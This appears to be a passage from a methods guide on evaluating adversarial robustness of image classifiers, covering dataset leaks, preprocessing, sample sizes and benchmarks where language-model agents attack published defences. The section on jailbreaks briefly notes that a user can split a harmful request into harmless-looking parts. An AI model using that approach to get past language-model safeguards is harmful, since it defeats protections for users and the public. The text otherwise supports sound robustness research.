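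Researchers can measure this without running a new attack by removing the listed duplicates from the per-image results and recalculating the score. Removing the duplicates also avoids using the replacement photographs, which came from the now-withdrawn Tiny Images collection.

Duplicates in a very large pre-training set seem less harmful. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) deleted test images that had near-duplicates in the pre-training data, and clean accuracy barely changed. A network trained on hundreds of millions of images probably memorises each one less.

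### Splits that separate frames of the same sign

GTSRB's training set has 30 video frames of each sign, so it shows only about 1,307 physical signs. Suppose a researcher sets aside a random 20% of the images for validation. Each validation frame then has, on average, 23 other frames of the same sign (0.8 × 29) among the remaining training images. The chance that it has none is 0.2²⁹, which is practically zero, so validation accuracy measures how well the network recognises signs it has already seen.

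The official test set contains different signs, so this leak doesn't directly raise test scores. But it can hide robust overfitting and so lead the researcher to train for too long. If a paper's main result is accuracy on such a random split, that score is too high, possibly by nearly as much as the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap is probably smaller on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

Splitting the data by physical sign, so that all frames of a sign stay together, prevents the leak. GTSRB's training file names begin with a number for the sign, followed by one for the frame. The 20 km/h class has only seven signs in the training set, so the researcher should hold out at least one sign from every class rather than draw signs purely at random. Training the same model on a random split of frames and on a split by sign shows how large the leak is.

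Random splits cause milder leaks in other datasets. On MNIST, they put digits by the same writers on both sides of the split, and on SVHN, they can put two digits from the same house number on opposite sides.

### Preprocessing before or after the attack

Attacks are normally applied after the image is resized and cropped. If the attack comes first, ε limits the change to the original image instead, and resizing and cropping then alter the perturbation.

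Suppose a program shrinks an image by averaging blocks of k × k pixels after the attack. An attacker who allows for this faces the following budgets:

- Under L∞, the budget stays the same. The average of several changes of at most ε is also at most ε, and changing the whole block by ε reaches that limit.
- Under L2, the budget is divided by k. To change one pixel of the small image by c, the attacker must change k² original pixels by c, which has an L2 norm of k × c.

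Shrinking a 448 × 448 image to 224 × 224 reduces an L2 budget of 2 to 1. An attack that ignores the resizing is also weaker under L∞, because resizing averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If the changes in a block have random signs, their average is typically half of ε.

Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block, so an attacker who knows which pixels are kept can use the whole L2 budget on them. Bicubic resizing gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. In a common version, the absolute weights for a point midway between four pixels add up to 1.56, so changes of ε in the original can become a change of 1.56ε in the resized image.

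Cropping after the attack removes any change outside the crop. If the crop keeps 57% of a photograph, a change spread evenly over the picture keeps √0.57, or about 75%, of its L2 norm. An attacker who knows the crop can avoid this loss by putting the whole change inside it.

JPEG compression after the attack acts as a defence, even when unintended. JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Random changes of 4 levels up or down per pixel typically shift each strength by about 4. At quality 75, a common setting, the rounding steps for brightness range from 5 to 61, so rounding removes most of the perturbation. If the real system compresses its images, the attack should include the compression step and use a smooth substitute for the rounding when it calculates gradients. Compressing images before the attack does not change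 the perturbation budget.

A tester can also compress attacked images by accident when saving them as JPEG files to try on another model. Saving them as PNG files avoids this but still rounds pixel values to whole grey levels. Restricted ImageNet's usual budget of 0.005 is 1.275 levels, so rounding reduces a full-size change to 1 level, which is 22% smaller.

Training can also introduce faults. Pan and Zufelt flipped training images at random on every dataset, including MNIST, where a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2. On GTSRB, flipping turns a "keep right" sign into "keep left" without changing its label. For a downloaded model, the simplest check is to compare its clean accuracy with the published figure for the same images. A clear difference suggests that the preprocessing is wrong.

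### Images that are unusually hard to attack

The choice of test images can raise a score even when the data have no faults. Pestana, Liu and colleagues, in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, deliberately collected pictures that are hard to perturb:

1. They downloaded about 1,000 recent Flickr pictures for each ImageNet class.
2. They kept the 434,337 that ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 all classified correctly.
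3. They attacked these with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255, and kept the 15,554 that all three networks still got right.

About 1.6% of the downloaded pictures remained. Pestana and colleagues named the collection ImageNet-R, but it has nothing to do with the better-known set of paintings and toys. They compared samples of 5,000 of these pictures with random ImageNet samples of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of undefended networks under PGD:

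| Network | Used to select the pictures? | Random ImageNet images, 0.01 | Hard-to-perturb, 0.01 | Hard-to-perturb, 0.02 | Hard-to-perturb, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | Under 1% | 54.1% | 26.1% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Under 1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 17.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | Under 1% | 100% | 54.6% | 22.9% |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score near 100% at 0.01 because the selection removed every picture on which they failed. VGG-16's score is better evidence because that network was not used in the selection. Three other networks also left out of it scored between 41% and 58%, so evidently many of the same pictures are hard for different networks to misclassify.

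A sample rich in such pictures makes a weak defence look strong. With BaRT's random transformations, a ResNet-50 was right on 11% of a sample of other pictures under PGD at 0.01 and on 98% of the hard-to-perturb ones. If one picture in five were hard to perturb, the measured accuracy would be

0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 11 = 28.4%

This is more than double the 11%, with no change to the defence.

A tester could create such a sample by accident, for example by keeping only pictures that several networks classify correctly. Drawing from a few classes could have the same effect, because the hard-to-perturb pictures were spread very unevenly across the 1,000 classes, and 396 classes had none. A simple classifier using 72 measurements of texture could tell hard-to-perturb pictures from others with 75% accuracy. Pictures with less contrast between neighbouring pixels were more likely to be hard to perturb.

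The best check is to attack an undefended network on the chosen images first. PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01 should reduce its accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%. If accuracy stays at 10%, either the attack is faulty or the sample is unusual, and running the same attack on a fresh random sample will show which.

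## Choosing datasets for a claim and judging a published choice

Even a dataset without faults can be wrong for a particular claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing a defence: to stop a real attacker, to find out how an algorithm behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines are from human ability. Testing a defence against a real attacker requires images like those the system will receive. Researchers comparing training methods can use CIFAR-10 because many published results exist for it.

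### From the claim to the datasets

The table gives the smallest set of datasets that could reasonably support each claim. These are judgements, based on how the datasets differ in classes, colour, image size and balance.

| Claim | Smallest useful set | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A new defence works on images in general | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k | Attacks designed for the defence; rotated, corrupted and noisy images |
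| A new attack is stronger than existing ones | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k | Public robust models; a defence that other attacks have broken |
| A detector catches adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k | An attacker who knows the detector; the rate of false alarms |
| A method can certify robustness | MNIST and CIFAR-10, plus Tiny ImageNet for larger networks | The number of images and the time limit; an attack on the certified images |
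| A colour-based attack fools classifiers | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, plus GTSRB if colour helps identify the class | Human viewers; a limit on the colour change |
| A physical attack works | New photographs of real objects, with GTSRB or a similar set to train the classifier | Several distances, angles and kinds of light |
| A backdoor defence works | CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | A common and a rare target class; several triggers |
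| A method still works on larger images | ImageNet-1k at 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and full size | The same training recipe at each size |

A group that can't afford to train on ImageNet can leave it out and claim only that its defence works on small photographs. Testing a new attack requires no training, since researchers can download robust models already trained on ImageNet or on small photographs. Carlini and colleagues advise trying a new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on models made weak on purpose, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

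One recommendation for detectors is to plot the share of attacks caught against the share of normal images wrongly rejected. MNIST alone would be a poor choice for testing them, because one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded relied on the blank border of MNIST images.

Software that certifies robustness can contain bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work that found errors in three established verification tools. An easy check is to attack the certified images, since a single success within the certified perturbation limit shows that a certificate is wrong.

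None of the eight datasets can show that a physical attack works. GTSRB is enough to train a classifier and design a sticker, but the evidence has to come from photographs of the altered sign, or from whole drives if the claim is about cars. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are a useful pair for testing backdoors because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, while GTSRB's class sizes vary widely.

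For a claim about image size, the three versions of ImageNet are a better test than CIFAR-10 against ImageNet, because only the resolution changes.

### Setting up the test

1. Write down the threat model, including the norm, the budget on a stated pixel scale, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's goal.
2. Choose one dataset for debugging and different ones for evidence.
3. Check that the evidence sets have the classes, colour and image size that the claim needs.
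4. Set the number of test images before seeing any results.
5. Train the same network without the defence and attack it in the same way.

Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a claim can't be tested properly without one. If a paper says only that its model is "robust", nobody can tell which successful attack would disprove the claim.

MNIST is good for debugging but leaves little room to show an improvement. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, Mądry and colleagues' defence reached 96.01% robust accuracy on MNIST under a 20-step attack, so a better defence could gain at most 4 points. Methods can also behave differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *MMA Training* (2018) reports that TRADES did better overall than MMA on MNIST but failed completely at a perturbation budget of 0.4. It also found that ensembles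 of PGD-trained models did poorly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and colleagues don't prescribe particular datasets, but some of their checks depend on the dataset:

- More complex datasets often need more attack steps. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. If doubling the number of steps breaks more images, the attack had too few.
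- People can often still read an MNIST digit with noise of 0.3 per pixel, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A CIFAR-10 model that stays accurate at 0.2 should arouse suspicion.
- The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9, so a model can't have a median robustness above that.
- A defence meant for more than images needs at least one test on something else, such as audio.

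They also recommend testing any defence that claims general robustness on rotations, common corruptions and random noise. Researchers should not train on these changes, because the test is meant to show how the defence handles changes it has not seen.

The baseline without the defence should keep every other change to the network. If this baseline still looks robust, something other than the defence is probably blocking the attack. A leaderboard average can't replace the baseline because, as Bunzel notes, these averages mix different network designs.

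If a full-size test is impractical, a reduced dataset should at least rank known methods correctly. In *MLS-Bench*, a set of research tasks for AI systems, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept a smaller setting only if existing methods keep their published ranking. A setting that fails this check is clearly unsuitable, but even if it passes, a new method could still behave differently at full size.

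### How many test images

For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. With 10,000 images it falls to 1.0 point, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

| Robust accuracy | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images |
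|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If two papers each test a model on their own random 1,000 images, the margin for the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.4 points at 50%. Testing both models on the same images is much more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Let q be the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right, and d the true lead of the better model. To have about an 80% chance of passing Yadav and Bottou's test for paired results, one needs roughly

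n = 6.5 × q / d²

If two models disagree on 10% of images, detecting a 1-point lead takes about 6,500 images, and detecting a 2-point lead takes about 1,600. A test with 1,000 images would usually miss a true 1-point lead.

Physical tests tend to use far fewer images. If a sticker works in all 15 photographs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, since a sticker with that failure rate would work in all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

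These margins account only for the choice of images, not for differences between training runs or a weak attack. Testing a model only with FGSM on 10,000 images gives a very precise estimate of its accuracy against FGSM, but doesn't measure its accuracy against stronger attacks.

### What ImageNet costs compared with CIFAR-10

By Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting, ten-step PGD training takes about 23 forward passes per image, 20 for the attack and 3 for the weight update. This gives the following comparison for one network design:

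| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Forward passes for one pass through the data | 1.15 million | 29.5 million |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Relative training computation | 1 | About 1,250 |
| Usual number of test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Relative testing computation | 1 | About 25 |

The ratios hold if computation grows in proportion to the number of values in the image. Many ImageNet networks shrink the image in their first layers, so the real ratios are often smaller. Many groups that cannot train an ImageNet model can still test an existing one.

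Ordinary comparisons on CIFAR-10 take little compute, but setting a record there now takes about as much as on ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 model took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, and the AdvXL record on ImageNet took about 1.9 × 10²¹ once gradient calculations are included.

### A worked choice: smoothing colour

Suppose a research group develops a defence that separates each image into brightness and colour, blurs the colour, and recombines the two before classification. The group believes that much of an attack lies in fine colour detail, which people barely see. It wants to claim that blurring the colour makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust on colour images in general.

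The threat model is an untargeted white-box L∞ attack, limited to 8/255 on small images and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacker knows about the blur and changes the original red, green and blue values, because changing the image after the blur would bypass the defence.

MNIST can't provide evidence about colour blurring because its images have no colour to blur, but this makes it very good for debugging. If the model copies the grey channel into three and the attack acts on the single original channel, switching the blur on or off shouldn't change the model's outputs. Any difference beyond rounding means there is a bug.

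The group picks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, the table's suggestions for a general defence. It adds GTSRB because blurring could harm a classifier that relies on a traffic sign's thin red rim. SVHN would add little, since the colour of a house number gives almost no information about the digit.

The group needs to compare its network with two versions of it, one without the blur and one with all colour removed. If removing colour helps as much as the blur does, the blur itself has no special value. The group also runs ReColorAdv, because L∞ attacks reveal little about robustness to larger shifts in colour.

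The group trains all three versions three times on each of the three small datasets. A CIFAR run with 100 passes through the data and a ten-step attack takes 50,000 × 100 × 23, or 115 million, forward passes. On ImageNet, the group has enough compute for only one run with the blur and one without, each with ten passes through the data and a three-step attack. Each run takes 1,281,167 × 10 × 9 forward passes, also about 115 million, but on images with 49 times as many values. The two ImageNet runs therefore take as much compute as 98 CIFAR runs, or about four times as much as all the small-image training.

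Here are invented results for one pair of models on each dataset, with and without the blur, under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Test images | Only the blurred model right | Only the plain model right | Lead of the blurred model | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 620 | 420 | 200 images (2.0 points) | 55 images |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 560 | 440 | 120 images (1.2 points) | 54 images |
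| ImageNet-1k | 5,000 | 160 | 140 | 20 images (0.4 points) | 29 images |
| GTSRB | 12,630 | 300 | 550 | −250 images (−2.0 points) | 50 images |

The gains on both CIFAR sets are too large to be due to chance, provided the other training runs agree, but the ImageNet lead could be due to chance.

On GTSRB the blurred model seems clearly worse, but the test images show only 421 signs, with 30 frames of each. If all frames of a sign gave the same result, the models would disagree on about 28 signs and the plain model would lead by about 8, slightly less than the 9 needed. The blur may well do harm on signs, but this test isn't enough to establish that.

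If the version without colour gains less, the group can say that blurring colour improves robustness on small photographs. It can't say that the defence works on colour images in general. If it had tested only on CIFAR-10, it would have had no reason to doubt that wider claim.

### Judging a study of four datasets

Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a sensible range of datasets. Chowdhury trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with FGSM, then retrained them on a mixture of normal and FGSM images and attacked them with FGSM again.

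| Dataset | Clean, before retraining | FGSM, before retraining | FGSM, after retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.19% | 49.32% | 71.17% | 21.85 |
| ImageNet | 74.26% | 46.70% | 70.01% | 23.31 |
| MNIST | 86.22% | 65.87% | 80.25% | 14.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.27% | 60.45% | 81.82% | 21.37 |

The results support two modest claims. Ordinary networks lost accuracy under a simple attack on all four datasets, and training on that attack restored much of the lost accuracy. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are many times the margin of error for 10,000 images.

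The study can't show that the retrained networks are robust, because it trained and tested them with the same one-step attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with FGSM or only with the attack used in training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports that a large CIFAR-10 network trained with MART scored 67.38% under FGSM but only 58.24% under 20-step PGD and 53.67% under an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Chowdhury's much simpler network scored higher than this one under FGSM, so either it had learned to resist FGSM in particular or it was tested with smaller perturbations.

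Chowdhury's attack budget is unclear. Chowdhury gives ε as 0.1 for all four datasets in one table and as 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in another, yet both tables list the same accuracies for the networks before retraining. Chowdhury also standardised the colour images but only divided the grey ones by 255. The true budget on CIFAR-10 could be anything from about 2 grey levels, if ε was 0.03 and the attack acted on standardised values, to about 26, if ε was 0.1 and the attack acted on pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

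Chowdhury's comparison can't support conclusions about colour. The grey datasets lost less accuracy under attack, which Chowdhury attributes to their features being less sensitive, but the colour datasets also had different preprocessing, and their networks had extra layers. The paper's description of the networks also groups CIFAR-10 with ImageNet as having many classes, although CIFAR-10 has ten, the same number as MNIST.

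Other details are also reasons for caution. The MNIST network's clean accuracy is 86.22%, far below the 97.3% that Xiao and colleagues got from a support vector machine, so it probably didn't train properly. Chowdhury doesn't say which version of ImageNet the study used, how many classes it had, or how accurate the retrained networks were on clean images. Chowdhury also writes that retraining helped most on the simpler datasets, but MNIST had the smallest gain.

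Most of these problems can be fixed without changing the datasets. Chowdhury could attack the same networks with AutoAttack at one stated budget per dataset, report clean accuracy after retraining, and name the ImageNet classes. Training one network architecture on colour and grey versions of the same photographs would be a better way to study colour.

### Do small-image tests still matter?

Many researchers who once attacked image classifiers now study large language models, some of which also accept images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this shift has made progress harder to measure. They call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem and note that it remains largely unsolved after a decade.

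They argue that the image problem is well defined because a wrong label is easy to recognise, a budget limits how much the attacker can change the image, and automatic attacks can use gradients to find strong examples. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce forbidden content, researchers have no formal definition of "harmful" and usually allow any input. People still find better attacks than automatic methods do. Companies also change their models without notice, so others may be unable to repeat a result.

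Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating even when the problem is vague. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems, such as robustness to pixel changes within a fixed limit. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, they are unlikely to solve broader ones.

Rando and colleagues also set out several opposing views. One is that the field has finally moved from an artificial problem to real security. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent, because a model must never give certain answers, whereas an image classifier must give the right answer for every picture. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A third is that newer language models are harder to attack. They agree that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case.

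The weakest step in the argument is inferring that the broad problem is hopeless because defences fail on the narrow one. A company can monitor users, limit their attempts and add separate filters, none of which a CIFAR-10 test allows. Such measures might make attacks rare without making any single model robust. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but worry that complicated, secret defences are hard to test.

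Carlini and colleagues made a related argument for pixel budgets in 2019, writing that a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. The tests on commercial cars are some evidence against this view, since most of the stickers that fooled research classifiers failed on the road. Robustness within one budget also doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models across several kinds of attack.

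Small-image tests are still useful for comparing training methods and for learning how attacks and defences work, but they are weak evidence about whether a large model is safe to release. A model that accepts both images and text can be attacked through the pixels of an input image, and the harm may be in any sentence the model writes. A score based on ten labels doesn't measure that harm.

### Current uses: testing AI systems as researchers

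The same datasets are now also used to test whether AI systems can do robustness research. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked them to break each one. The agent must alter 1,000 images per defence, within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 on MNIST. The ImageNet budget is twice the one RobustBench uses, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

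The benchmark has 51 defences from research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The team could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code, so anyone who plans to compare a new method with many old ones may struggle to get the old code working.

An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences, according to the main text, though a figure caption gives nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the research defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, so outdated code, rather than strong defences, caused many of the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could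 do.

Even a perfect attacker probably couldn't score 100% on the benchmark. It includes TRADES, which has a clean accuracy of 85.4%, so an attack would have to more than halve that, to below 42.7%. AutoAttack leaves a TRADES model at about 53%, and there is no sign that a better attack could remove another 10 points. For defences like TRADES, the halving rule measures the strength of the defence more than the skill of the attacker.

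MLS-Bench tests whether AI systems can invent better methods. One of its 140 tasks is to improve adversarial training, and the existing methods to beat include PGD training, TRADES and MART. Lyu and colleagues score each new method in four settings: a small network on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10, and one on CIFAR-100. Tasks on attacks use the CIFAR sets, and a task on filtering out backdoored training images uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST.

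The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, which lowers the score of a method that works in only some of them. Scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.40 but a geometric mean of 0.33, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. A method that exploits MNIST's black and white pixels but fails on photographs therefore gets a low overall score.

Across the eight tasks on attacks, robustness and privacy, the best existing human methods scored 45.6 and the best AI system tested, GPT-5.4, scored 39.4. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in May 2026.

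The choice of datasets keeps computing time down. All 140 tasks together take about 705 hours on an H100, a fast AI chip, or about five hours per task on average. But a high score on the adversarial training task would support a claim only about images of up to 32 × 32 pixels. The backdoor task's three original datasets all have classes of equal size. Adding GTSRB would show whether a filter wrongly flags the few genuine images of a rare sign as poisoned.
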